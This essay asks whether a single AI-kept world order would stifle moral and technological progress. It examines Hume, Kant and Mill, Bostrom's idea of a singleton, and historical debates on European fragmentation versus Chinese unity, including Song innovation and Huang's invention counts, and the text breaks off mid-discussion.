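# Would a world kept in order by one AI system suppress the variation that moral and technological progress needs?

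## The claim that progress needs variation, and what a single AI-kept order would be

Political fragmentation is the division of a region among several self-governing states, such as city-states, kingdoms or empires. Europe has been divided in this way ever since the Western Roman Empire fell, and many historians and economists count this among the reasons for its later wealth and learning, because a thinker or inventor whom one government turned away could try another. This explanation draws on a more general claim that societies improve by trying different things side by side and keeping what works. If this is true, it counts against some hopes for advanced AI, because a world in which one AI system kept the peace everywhere might be very safe but eventually stop improving.

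Suppose one AI system settles every dispute and prevents every war. When two countries quarrel over a shared river, each submits its case, the system rules the same afternoon, and neither country can raise an army to resist. Daily life looks much as before. Parliaments still meet, families keep their own wedding and funeral rites, and each country keeps its flag, its language and most of its laws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) imagined something close to this in *What is a Singleton?*. He described a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day because it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security.

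An AI-mediated order is one in which AI systems settle disputes, enforce rules and prevent violence between people and polities. The order considered here bans no customs or books, but it is uncertain whether the differences that remain would keep producing improvements. They may have done so in the past only because independent powers backed them.

### Where the worry comes from

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". For Hume, the states must be both independent and in contact with one another. Economists still trace the argument about Europe to him. *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital* (Delabastita, Hoste and Maes, 2026) does so, but finds that Europe's borders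 also kept talented people from moving.

Hume thought rivalry between neighbouring states was an obvious spur to progress, but he gave more weight to how small territories limit power and authority. An act of oppression in a distant province of a large state goes unnoticed by the rest of the country, while in a small state everybody hears of it. By authority Hume meant the deference that a great name or a fashionable doctrine commands. Borders check this too, because neighbours do not share the local prejudice. The French eagerly adopted Descartes's philosophy, but other nations found its weak points, and Newton's theory got its hardest scrutiny from foreigners.

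Four decades later, in Prussia, Immanuel Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that rivalry itself develops human talents. People seek company while wanting everything their own way, a habit he called "unsocial sociability", and the resistance they meet from one another overcomes their laziness. Without it, he thought, they would live like the contented shepherds of Arcadia and their talents would never appear. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past the others for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. Kant was praising opposition under law, so his argument does not defend disorder.

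Kant applied the same thought to states. None of them could neglect its own culture without losing power and influence to the rest. That penalty is the part of his argument most vulnerable in an AI-kept world, where a government that lets its schools decay loses no province to a better-schooled neighbour. Kant wrote that even a lawful peace among states carries the danger that the vitality of mankind "may fall asleep". He recommended the peace anyway, because war and the constant preparation for it were already stunting human development. How serious the danger is depends on whether rivalry needs a threat behind it, and there is some reason to think it does not always. Hume argues in *Of the Jealousy of Trade* that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them, and the rivalry he describes is between manufacturers.

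John Stuart Mill's version of the claim needs neither armies nor markets, only people who differ and can see how others live. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for experiments in living, in which people try different ways of life and others can learn from them. He thought Europe owed its progress wholly to its "plurality of paths". In his account, individuals, classes and nations went different ways, tried to force one another onto their own road, mostly failed, and in time accepted the good things the others had found. Progress comes through comparison, because people usually first notice a fault in their own way of living, or a chance to combine its merits with another's, when they meet someone unlike themselves. A world kept in order by one AI might still have plenty of people who differ and can see how others live.

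Hume and Mill both used China as the contrary case. In Hume's account, the empire had one language and one law, so the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread throughout it, and later generations did not dare dispute it. In Mill's, China received excellent customs early, impressed them very effectively on everyone, gave office to the people who absorbed them best, and then stopped progressing for thousands of years. This is weak as history, because neither writer names an invention that uniformity stifled, and Hume himself had warned a few pages earlier that historians of learning are apt to "assign causes which never existed". But as a hypothesis, Mill's version fits the AI case uncomfortably well, because he attributes stagnation to good rules taught well, and rule by a wise and patient AI would resemble that more than it would resemble tyranny.

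Hume and Mill also worried that people may improve less when good work is done for them, a concern that has little to do with the number of states. Hume suspected that the many Italian paintings brought into England had discouraged English painters. Mill imagined machines that could build houses, fight battles and try lawsuits. He thought replacing living people with them would be a considerable loss, because judgement, like muscle, improves only with use. A population that never has to settle its own quarrels may get worse at judging, even if its customs are varied.

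### Variation, selection and retention

*On Liberty* came out in the same year as Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and later writers restated its argument in Darwin's terms. Their version requires variation, selection and retention. Variation means differences in beliefs, practices, institutions or techniques that exist at the same time and can be compared. Selection is a process by which some variants spread and others dwindle, and retention is a way of keeping and copying the favoured ones. The labels differ slightly between authors. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the core of the biological version as variation, heredity and differences in fitness, while Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, finds variation, competition and inheritance in Darwin and applies them to culture.

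The scheme is easier to judge with a technique and a moral rule set next to each other.

| | A pump for draining mines | A rule that creditors may enslave debtors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Different mines run different designs | Some polities have the rule and others do not |
| Selection | Owners compare the water raised for each load of fuel and buy the better pump | Debtors flee, preachers and jurists object, neighbours notice that lending survives without the rule; conquest and the influence of rich lenders also decide |
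| Retention | Drawings, apprentices, the machines themselves | Statutes, religious teaching, upbringing |

The problem is in the middle row, selection. Anyone can measure how well a pump works, and that measure is close to what its owners want. A moral rule, however, can spread for reasons unrelated to its merits, for instance because the polity that holds it has the larger army. Variation and selection are enough to produce moral change, but they produce improvement only if selection favours better rules at least slightly. Whether it does is an empirical question that the scheme leaves open.

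Conditions that favor variation can also undermine retention. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) illustrates this with a crystal forming in a solution. If the solution is too hot, no arrangement of molecules lasts, but at absolute zero nothing moves, so no new arrangement can form. War affects societies roughly as heat affects the crystal. Hume was inclined to think that breaks in the history of learning would be useful, because they overthrow old authorities, if they did not also destroy the books. He also held that law leads to security, security to curiosity, and curiosity to knowledge. A lasting peace therefore helps retention, and that gain would have to be weighed against any variation lost under an AI-kept order.

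Bickhard and Campbell offer a partial answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent arbiter could work out better pumps and better laws by thinking, without any trials. They argue that when a process regularly meets some standard, it does so either by luck or because something guided it, and that the guidance came either from luck or from earlier selection. On this view, foresight is stored trial and error, and it should be most reliable on questions that resemble ones already tried. The argument is philosophical, with no experiment behind it, and it allows for trials inside a simulation. Simulated trials seem quite possible for pumps, but it is less clear how a simulation would reveal what it is like to live under a new marriage law for twenty years.

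### What a singleton is

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The arbiter in the river case has the first power, because nobody can raise an army against it, and nearly has the second, because deciding every border dispute in effect allocates territory. An AI-mediated order would not be a singleton if each country ran its own AI system and the systems settled disputes by treaty, because a country could still withdraw.

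Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. He also counted cases without a ruler, such as all advanced cultures converging on the same values, or a single moral code spreading because its followers favour one another and so put outsiders at a disadvantage. He wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine running one might even increase diversity on purpose if that served its goals.

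He argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone wants. His argument against it was that a world of many states can recover from failure in ways that a singleton gone bad could not. Competitors may overtake or invade a stagnant state, its people may emigrate, better techniques may arrive from abroad, and more flourishing societies may inspire reformers at home.

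The milder order of the river case removes invasion from the list by design, but emigration, borrowing and example could all continue between countries as long as the arbiter permits them. No one, however, would have exit from the arbiter itself, meaning the ability to leave its authority for one that does not answer to it. People could still flee a bad king for a neighbouring country, but a bad principle in the arbiter's rulings would apply in every country they fled to. Bostrom added that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, which would turn such a mistake into lock-in, a state of affairs in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

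### Unity, stability and uniformity

The worry about an AI-kept order conflates three conditions that can exist separately: political unity (one highest authority), stability (lasting peace and order), and uniformity (the absence of variation). The texts that started the argument contain counterexamples to each of its steps, from one authority to sameness and from sameness to stagnation.

Having many governments does not guarantee many ways of thinking. Medieval Europe had dozens of rulers, but according to Hume, the Catholic Church was "really one large state within itself" and admitted only Aristotle's philosophy into all the schools. Mill saw uniformity returning in his own century. The nations of Europe were as separate as ever, but schooling, railways, commerce and the rule of public opinion were making their inhabitants alike, and he feared the disappearance of any "substantive power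 in society" with an interest in sheltering unpopular views. Bostrom's liberal singleton would allow variation under a single authority, but he describes it only as a possibility, and no one has yet seen one on a world scale.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred a federation of separate states to one universal monarchy because he thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He predicted that such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the beginnings of good, and then collapse into anarchy. He thought real peace rests on lively competition among people's energies, and that despotism brings quiet by sapping them. His prediction of collapse depends on the limits of eighteenth-century administration, such as slow couriers and governors whom nobody could watch. An AI system that could attend to every village at once might not have those limits. In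 that case, we could no longer count on a universal monarchy to collapse, and Kant's objection to living under one would still apply.

The argument therefore depends on how unity would produce uniformity. One possible mechanism is consistency. A court that hears every case in the world and tries to treat like cases alike will tend to spread one understanding of property, injury or what parents owe their children, even if it never forbids a custom. Another is deference, which Hume feared most, if people come to treat the arbiter's reasoning as the last word on questions that nobody brought before it. Either would also raise the risk of correlated error, in which many decision-makers make the same mistake because they share a source, a model or an authority. Variety is worth having as insurance against such errors, even where it leads to no discoveries. *Of the Jealousy of Trade* makes the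 economic version of this point, that a people with many manufactures suffers less when one of them fails than a people that depends on one great industry.

### What counts as progress

A minimal definition of progress is enough for technology. Mill remarked that his contemporaries continually made mechanical inventions and kept each one until a better one replaced it. Technical progress in this sense means that people become able to do something they could not do before, or to do it at lower cost, and keep that ability. The definition does not require that the new ability make anyone happier.

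Moral progress is harder to define than technological progress, and change alone is not enough. Mill complained of a society that allowed any change "provided all change together", as fashions in dress do, without asking whether the change was an improvement. Kant warned against mistaking good manners for morality. A minimal standard that avoids most of the philosophical dispute is the capacity to correct errors. People with this capacity can come to see that a practice they accept wrongs someone, then end it and keep it ended. Philosophers who believe in moral facts and those who think morality is a human construction will describe the "seeing" differently, but both can agree that a society that loses this capacity has lost something valuable. Readers who think there are no moral errors to find can set aside the moral half of the question and consider only the technological half.

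Mill's case for moral variation is conditional. He defended diversity of opinion because people are fallible and mostly hold half-truths, and he considered it good only until they became much better at seeing every side of a question. His argument would give someone convinced that an AI arbiter already had the right answers little reason to keep rival answers alive.

Preserving different polities can also harm people. Mill's experimenters were adults who tried a way of life at their own risk, whereas Hume's neighbouring states tried theirs on their subjects. A child born into a polity that permits debt slavery did not choose to live there, and an arbiter that protects variation among polities has to decide how much of this to allow.

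## The argument from Europe's competing states

Hume's remark about neighbouring states has grown into a large literature on why western Europe industrialised before China. Economic historians call the income gap that opened between the two regions, mostly after 1750, the Great Divergence. Eric Jones gave the argument its modern form in *The European Miracle* (1981), where he credited a "states system" of small rival powers with much of Europe's growth. The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied it to thinkers and inventors. The historian Walter Scheidel went furthest, arguing in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the absence of any Europe-wide empire after Rome was the single most important precondition for modern economic growth.

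Rome had ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. Scheidel examined seven moments when someone might have rebuilt a comparable empire, from the eastern Roman campaigns of the sixth century to Napoleon. He concluded that no small change in events would have led to such an empire at any of them. China's Han empire also broke up, but a new dynasty reunited the country in the sixth century, and later dynasties did so again.

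The contrast between Europe and China is one of degree, though. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count in which China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911, a little over half. Scheidel answers that an empire did not have to last to do harm, because each reunification cut short the gains from competition. That is plausible, but it makes his thesis harder to test, because a divided period in China without an industrial revolution no longer counts against it.

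### Exit, imitation, selection and bargaining

Exit is the simplest of the mechanisms. Jones wrote that Europeans whose rulers overtaxed or threatened them could "slip away over a frontier into a more tolerant country", while merchants in the great Asian empires mostly could not. *Divided We Stand, United We Fall* (Karayalcin, 2005) models this formally. Its rulers are purely selfish, but they tax less and supply more order and justice because they compete for mobile subjects and capital. An emperor faces no such competition because his tax base cannot leave. Karayalcin notes that the young Ottoman state generally taxed more lightly than the neighbours it later conquered, and that taxes in Mughal India rose during the seventeenth century from the level set under the emperor Akbar. Both cases fit the idea that rulers are gentler while their subjects still have alternatives.

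Writers who could not leave their country could still publish abroad. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence when a publisher in Leiden brought out his *Discorsi* in 1638. Mokyr writes in VoxEU that Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam printed "Hamburg" on the title page of the *Tractatus* to mislead the censors. New ideas spread even though many rulers wanted to suppress them, because those rulers could not coordinate across borders.

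Rulers also copied one another. Mokyr's examples run from Peter the Great's reforms in Russia to the American panic over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* reprints passages from *Escape from Rome* in which Scheidel describes a feedback. The more some states improved their taxes, armies and technology, the more pressure the rest faced to keep up. The historian Edward Gibbon observed in the 1780s that "fear and shame" restrained Europe's tyrants. Fear requires an army, but shame works through yardstick comparison, in which people judge their own rulers by how others visibly fare under different ones. Shame could therefore survive in a world without war. We cannot tell from European history how well it would work alone, because Europe's rulers nearly always felt both.

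The case for selection is weaker. Scheidel argues that a durable system of states rewarded what worked and preserved the gains, because no empire periodically absorbed the major powers. But war selects for the ability to win wars. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, observes that the city-states of classical Greece and medieval Italy grew rich, attracted predatory neighbours and increasingly could not afford to defend themselves. By one estimate, Britain did not surpass the output per head of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. Some small, rich states, such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, held out for centuries because their wealth bought more military strength than their size suggested. Even so, a process that eliminated many of Europe's most prosperous governments is poor evidence that better-run states spread.

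Bargaining, by contrast, explains why Europe's kings ended up sharing power with parliaments. The Roman tax system gradually disappeared in the west, so medieval kings were poor and had to negotiate with nobles, towns and clergy for money and soldiers. Over time this made their position safer, and Koyama cites evidence that from the ninth century European rulers lasted longer in office than Middle Eastern ones. But Chinese emperors also became more secure over the same period without parliaments, apparently because succession within the dynasty became more reliable.

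Rivalry between European states could also have produced autocracy instead of parliaments. In ancient China, competition among the Warring States made each of them more centralised and autocratic. Scheidel thinks Europe escaped this because power was also divided inside each state. Kings claimed political authority, lords and knights controlled the soldiers, the Church controlled religious teaching, and merchants controlled a growing share of the money. If he is right, independent bodies within countries contributed at least as much to the rise of parliaments as the number of countries did.

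### Columbus and the Ming fleets

Columbus's voyage is the standard example of a project with several possible patrons. Around 1484 he asked John II of Portugal to pay for a westward voyage to Asia, and John refused after his experts advised against it. Columbus moved to Spain, where a royal commission also rejected the plan, while his brother Bartholomew tried the English and French courts. Ferdinand and Isabella finally agreed in 1492. If John had ruled all of Europe, his refusal might have ended the project.

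The Ming dynasty had the ships and the money much earlier. Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese court sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. Then the court stopped the voyages, and China had no second ruler an admiral could take the idea to. Scheidel, as Koyama quotes him, calls the episode "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". In his account, the court spent enormous sums for no tangible benefit and gave up as soon as political preferences changed.

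Historians disagree about how to interpret the two stories. Some think the Ming fleets show that Chinese sailors could have done what Europeans did, so Europe's expansion into the Atlantic was largely luck. Scheidel replies that motive mattered more than ships. Rivalry gave European states a lasting reason to send men overseas, whereas the Ming voyages served the dynasty's prestige. Independent trading cities such as Genoa also supplied much of the Europeans' seamanship.

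Columbus's plan is also a poor example of a good idea refused by a foolish king. The Portuguese experts were right that Asia was much farther away than he claimed, and he survived only because the Americas were in the way. The Ming officials who ended an expensive display also had a reasonable case. Europe's advantage in this comparison therefore came from trying more gambles, including ones that most experts thought foolish, rather than from better judgement. One large success could make up for many failures. Trying more gambles may not even require many states. The Spanish court that accepted Columbus had earlier turned him down, so an applicant with only one possible patron might sometimes succeed by waiting.

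### Why division needed a shared intellectual community

India, the Middle East and Africa were politically fragmented for much of their history and did not industrialise. Mokyr treats this as a serious objection in his VoxEU column, and answers that thinkers also need a large audience. Writing a book on astronomy takes the same effort whether a hundred people read it or ten thousand. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton reasoned the same way in 1769, when he told James Watt that Watt's steam engine was not worth making for three counties but was well worth making for the whole world. A continent of small, closed states would have given its thinkers too few readers to reward the work.

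Europe avoided this because its scholars already shared Latin, the classics and the institutions of the Church, and by 1500 they had printing presses and a better postal service. They called their community the Republic of Letters. Mokyr describes it as a market for ideas, in which thinkers competed to persuade a shared audience spread across many states. Political borders protected differing ideas, and this audience did much of the selecting among them. Members expected any claim to be challenged, however eminent its author. When William Harvey argued that blood circulates, Europe's universities at first condemned the theory, but physicians across the continent examined it and it eventually prevailed.

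One disputed part of this account is whether learning had much to do with industry. Mokyr admits that few eighteenth-century inventions came purely from science, but he thinks artisans' progress would have stalled without a growing understanding of nature. The marine chronometer, which let sailors find their longitude, drew on both craft and science. The clockmaker John Harrison built it, but the mathematician Gemma Frisius had suggested the principle two centuries earlier.

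The other dispute is over how much the shared culture added. Scheidel, in *Excerpts from Escape from Rome*, suspects that competition mattered more, and calls it an "unanswerable question" whether division would have been enough by itself. Mokyr's condition also leaves few cases to study, because few regions have had both many independent states and one community of scholars for centuries. Classical Greece looks like another such region, and some historians credit it with several centuries of strong growth, though it never industrialised.

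### War as a tournament

The argument from rivalry is most precise for gunpowder weapons. They originated in China, and Japanese soldiers discovered volley fire, in which ranks of musketeers take turns to shoot and reload, some twenty years before western Europeans did. Yet by the late seventeenth century Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman forces had all fallen behind those of western Europe. The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks "competition" is too vague an explanation. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he describes European warfare more specifically as a winner-take-all tournament.

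In this model, as Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) explains, a ruler's odds of winning rise with the resources he spends on fighting. The simplest version has two rulers who fight over a prize worth P. Ruler 1 puts in effort z₁ and ruler 2 puts in z₂, and each ruler's chance of victory is his share of the total. A unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂, which depend largely on how easily each can raise taxes, and keeping an army at all costs a fixed amount b. Ruler 1 therefore chooses z₁ to maximise

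P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b,

and ruler 2 does the same with his own costs. If both fight, their total effort comes to P/(c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If a unit of effort costs each ruler 1, each puts in 25 units, wins half the time and expects a net gain of 15. If one ruler's unit cost rises to 3, he would win only a quarter of the time and lose about 4 on average if he fought, so he stays out and there is no war. Hoffman adds learning by doing, in which rulers discover better weapons and tactics by fighting, and peace stops the learning. On this view, a dominant empire loses its military edge because nobody nearby expects to gain by challenging it.

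Frequent war leads to rapid progress only if rulers also spend heavily on it, fight with gunpowder rather than older weapons, and face few obstacles to adopting what others have discovered. Eighteenth-century India is the test case. It had constant war after the Mughal empire declined, but according to The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, entrenched elites blocked the collection of revenue. Improvements in weapons came mainly from European experts.

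Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, collected surviving prices for artillery, handguns and gunpowder in England, France and Germany. If a musket becomes cheaper while the wages, iron and wood that go into it do not, its makers must have become more productive, so he estimated how fast weapon prices fell after allowing for changes in the cost of inputs. Most of them fell between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. According to a restatement of his figures by the website heltaher, the relative price of an English pistol fell sixfold between 1556 and 1706, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Productivity growth sustained for so long was almost unknown in preindustrial economies.

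The price records are patchy, and the method assumes that weapon makers competed freely. Hoffman defends that assumption in detail. He also argues that his figures probably understate progress, since they leave out tactics, training and most of naval warfare. The historian Tonio Andrade objects to the contrast with Asia, because China too was often divided and at war before the Qing dynasty imposed peace in 1683. But Andrade accepts that rivalry between states drove military innovation, and the tournament model would predict a slowdown after 1683.

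The model is therefore good evidence that lasting peace can slow a technology's progress. But that technology is weaponry, which a peaceful world needs less, and Hoffman deliberately sets aside the harm done by the fighting when he argues that weapons improved. Weapon prices also don't show whether the same wars sped up or delayed improvements in farming, textiles or medicine.

### Why Europe stayed divided

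If prosperity or a taste for liberty kept Europe divided, the division might be a result of Europe's success rather than a cause. The scientist Jared Diamond proposed an earlier cause, geography. He argued that mountains, forests and a jagged coast, which he called "fractured land", made Europe hard to conquer. Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous. About a third of China's traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with around 6 per cent of Europe.

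Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested the idea by simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, roughly a day's walk, and made every hexagon an independent state in 1000 BCE. The simulation then runs for 500 rounds of five years. Fertile cells get into border wars more often, and the winner takes the losing cell. When states i and j fight, the chance that i wins is

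Yᵢ/(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1/(1 + d),

where Y is the farm output of all a state's territory and d is the difficulty of the harder of the two cells, whether from rugged ground, heat or cold. With equal states and a difficulty of 2, each side wins one time in six and the other four end in stalemate. Border cells can also break away, and do so more often from large states.

The researchers measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's territory and adding up the squares. A single state scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. Over 30 runs, China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and approached 1 by the end, while Europe was still at about 0.2 in 1500. When the researchers removed all obstacles to conquest, China still united first and Europe followed a few centuries later. Keeping the obstacles but making fertility equal everywhere barely changed the results. The two regions united at a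 similar pace only when the researchers both removed the obstacles and made fertility equal.

This largely answers Hoffman's objection. China has more mountains, but they do not break up its northern plain, a large fertile core from which one state could overpower the rest. Europe's best land is scattered, and its mountains separate several cores of similar size. The model does less well on other cases. It produced large empires in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States until the researchers added details about disease and the slow spread of maize. It also failed to produce anything like the full Roman Empire, even when they gave Rome better harvests and a military advantage.

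The simulation does not measure invention or income. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues deliberately left out the effect of division on economic growth, so their results explain why Europe stayed divided but do not establish that division helped. The results do make it less likely that European wealth or culture caused the division. Geography could still have enriched Europe in another way, for instance because long coastlines make trade by sea cheap. Europe's many states would then be another effect of its geography rather than a cause of its wealth.

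### Did Europe succeed despite its divisions?

Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Bin Wong start from the same difference in political scale and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Summarising their book, *Before and Beyond Divergence*, in the History News Network article *Why Did China Fall Behind Europe?*, Wong wrote that Europe succeeded "despite rather than because of political competition". In their view, Europe was poor for much of its history because it was at war. China was more often peaceful and unified, and it developed large markets in which regions could specialise. The Qing emperors' policies of expanding farming, keeping taxes low and leaving internal trade alone were sensible anywhere before 1750.

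In their account, war did have one useful by-product, because it made the countryside dangerous and so led European manufacturers to work mostly in towns, while much Chinese manufacturing stayed in villages. Labour cost more relative to capital in towns, which gave Europeans a reason to use machines. Machines had no clear cost advantage until after 1750, and by then Europeans had centuries of experience with them.

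Political division still matters in this account, but only because it happened to make labour expensive. Nobody had to flee a censor or copy a better-run neighbour, and anything else that raised the price of labour could have had the same effect. If Rosenthal and Wong are right, European history gives much less reason to fear that a lasting peace would end progress. But their account is better at explaining why Europeans wanted machines than how they learned to design them, which Mokyr's market for ideas addresses more directly.

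In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz attributed England's lead over China mainly to coal and colonies. He compared England with the Yangtze delta, the richest part of China, and found the two roughly level economically until late in the eighteenth century. England had coal within easy reach of its industries, while the delta was far from China's main deposits. The Americas also supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would have taken scarce land to produce at home, a saving known as "ghost acreage". Scheidel replies that European states acquired colonies because they were rivals. Rivalry may explain the colonies, but it cannot explain the coal, which would have been under Britain however many states Europe had. Peer Vries, a historian of the divergence, has challenged those who credit the state system to show exactly how it connects "political power and steam power". Scheidel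 accepts this as the right challenge, but the institutions and culture he offers as the connection are in dispute.

Mokyr has since helped to move the starting point of the divergence back by several centuries. In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), he, Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini trace it to how medieval people cooperated outside the state. In China, clans increasingly provided welfare and education and settled disputes. In Europe, where the Church's marriage rules had weakened wider families, unrelated people formed corporations such as guilds, universities, monasteries and self-governing towns. Their unrelated members had to write down rules, choose officers and limit the officers' powers, and European states later adopted many of these practices. Gaddo (2026) explains in a review of the book, also titled *Two Paths to Prosperity*, that rivalry between states came later and built on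 this difference.

In an interview with Orlando, in *Why Europe and China Took Different Paths*, Tabellini said that wars strengthened the state only where rulers could negotiate with organised bodies, such as autonomous cities and assemblies. That would explain why China's Warring States fought for centuries without producing a parliament. It also suggests that some of the variation credited to Europe's borders came from bodies that could, in principle, exist under a single government.

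Scheidel would doubt that corporations could have kept their independence under an empire. He points out that Christianity in Byzantium and Russia adapted well to imperial rule, and argues that the western Church could defy kings only because no ruler was strong enough to control it. He thinks a surviving Roman empire would have managed its church as Byzantium did and never adopted guilds, communes or parliaments. On this reading, corporations were one of the ways fragmentation had its effect. We can't use medieval Europe to separate the two explanations, because it had both fragmentation and corporations at once.

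### What a comparison of two regions can prove

Comparing Europe with China can refute overly simple claims. The Ming fleets show that a unified state could mount voyages on a scale that no European ruler of the time attempted. The comparison can also confirm that a mechanism operated at least once. Galileo's book came out in Leiden, where a censor with authority over the whole continent could have tried to stop it.

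It is hard to measure how much the mechanism mattered. Europe and China differed in their number of states, but also in kinship, religion, coal, access to the Americas and exposure to nomadic armies from the steppe. With two cases and at least six differences, many explanations fit equally well. More centuries of data from the same two regions do not help much, because most of the differences lasted for centuries. Industrialisation also began only once and then spread by imitation, so nobody can check whether a second, independent case would have needed political division. Koyama, who has argued for the importance of fragmentation, concedes that scholars do not yet know "how much it mattered".

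The usual remedy is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Scheidel did this carefully for Europe by looking for moments when an empire might have returned. Studying how China might have developed if it had stayed divided for a thousand years would be more informative for his thesis, but Koyama notes that no one has yet worked that case out in full. Scholars also started from Europe's success and then looked for what was unusual about Europe, which will turn up some lasting difference whether or not it caused the success. Cases chosen for other reasons are a fairer test. The hardest of these for the theory to explain is Song China, a large empire that was among the most inventive societies of its time.

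## Unified states that innovated and divided regions that did not

The Song dynasty governed most of China from 960 to 1127, and the south until 1279. In those three centuries the Chinese put movable type, gunpowder and the compass to practical use. Dong and Cheng (2024), in *Neo-Confucianism and the rise of science and technology in Medieval China*, describe a surge of invention that extended to metallurgy, shipbuilding and civil engineering. Bi Sheng invented movable type about four hundred years before Gutenberg. By the thirteenth century workshops were processing hemp thread on water-powered machines like those Europe used in the 1700s. Dong and Cheng say that Mokyr's argument about a market for ideas "fails to explain" this surge under one empire.

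The economy grew too. The government registered 6.2 million households in 980 and 17.5 million in 1101, though some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, since Song officials surveyed households every few years. Farm output more than doubled, canals carried trade between regions and ironmakers burned coal, according to an Economist passage on Johan Norberg's book *Peak Human*, reprinted by Econlib. Books became so cheap that one philosopher complained people would stop learning the classics by heart. Not every feature of the Song economy was new. *Dispelling the Myth of the “Tang-Song Transition Theory”* (Yang 2020) argues that private landholding, for instance, went back to the Qin and Han dynasties, more than a thousand years earlier.

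The Song was only partly a unified state. It ruled most Chinese people, but it never defeated the states to its north. From 1005 it paid the Khitan state of Liao silk and silver every year to keep the peace. In 1127 the Jurchens, who had destroyed Liao, sacked the Song capital and took the north. Dong and Cheng think these threats made scholars anxious about the empire's survival and turned many of them towards practical subjects such as medicine and farming. The Song therefore had the same fear that Gibbon thought restrained Europe's rulers.

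The option of leaving for a rival state seems to have mattered much less. The northern states had far fewer people, and the usual accounts of Song printing or ironmaking do not involve inventors taking a rejected idea across the border. Almost every empire had a dangerous neighbour, so if defenders of the European argument count the Song as one member of a system of states, they have hardly any unified states left to test the theory against.

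### Ten thousand inventions

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, accepts that the Song were inventive but thinks China was most inventive earlier, while it was divided. The Han empire collapsed in 220, and rival kingdoms fought over its territory for about 360 years until the Sui dynasty reunited it. Huang calls this period the Han–Sui interregnum and compares it to Europe after Rome.

Huang's evidence is a database built mainly from the work of Joseph Needham, a British biochemist turned historian who oversaw a survey of Chinese science. Needham asked why China did not industrialise after leading the world in technology for so long. Huang explains in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* that he and his Chinese collaborators spent six years digitising Needham's 27 volumes with some 40 research assistants. They also used a history of science and technology from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.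 The database has 10,350 entries covering the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD, according to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), a Jesus College, Cambridge summary of one of Huang's lectures.

Huang counts the inventions in each period and divides by the population. He said on the podcast Manifold that this figure was a quarter to a third lower under the Tang and Song dynasties than at its earlier peak, and fell towards zero under the Ming and Qing. This would put the start of China's decline in the sixth century, about a thousand years before the usual date.

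He blames the imperial examinations, the *keju*, which the Sui dynasty introduced to recruit officials. Candidates memorised Confucian texts of 300,000 to 400,000 characters. Clerks recopied their scripts so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and more than half of those who passed came from families with no earlier success. Huang admires the system's fairness but thinks it did damage by training millions of boys in one body of thought and drawing talent away from every career except government service. Nobles and merchants lost influence, until the emperor had no serious rivals at home. The *keju* is probably the closest historical precedent for a whole society submitting its judgement to one competent, impartial assessor, so whether Huang is right matters for the AI case.

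The most obvious weakness of Huang's score is that it weights all inventions equally, so gunpowder counts for no more than a minor tool. To address this, he listed about 100 major inventions, multiplied their weight by 50 or 100, and found the same pattern. This is a serious check, because at a weight of 100 those inventions count for about as much as the other ten thousand combined. He also argues that equal weights suit the question, because an industrial revolution depends on how widely people use inventions rather than on how brilliant they are. But a count of inventions does not measure use either, and the Song look strongest on use, with their cheap books and coal-fired iron.

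The count could be biased in either direction. Printing preserved Song texts far better than texts from the third century, which should raise the Song score and makes Huang's finding more striking. But Huang relies on Needham's judgment of what counts as an invention, and Needham was especially interested in how early the Chinese had each technique, so his volumes may record a first appearance and omit later improvements. Needham himself thought the "major focal point" of any Chinese science lay in the Song, and Dong and Cheng cite a separate count that also puts the Northern Song ahead of other dynasties.

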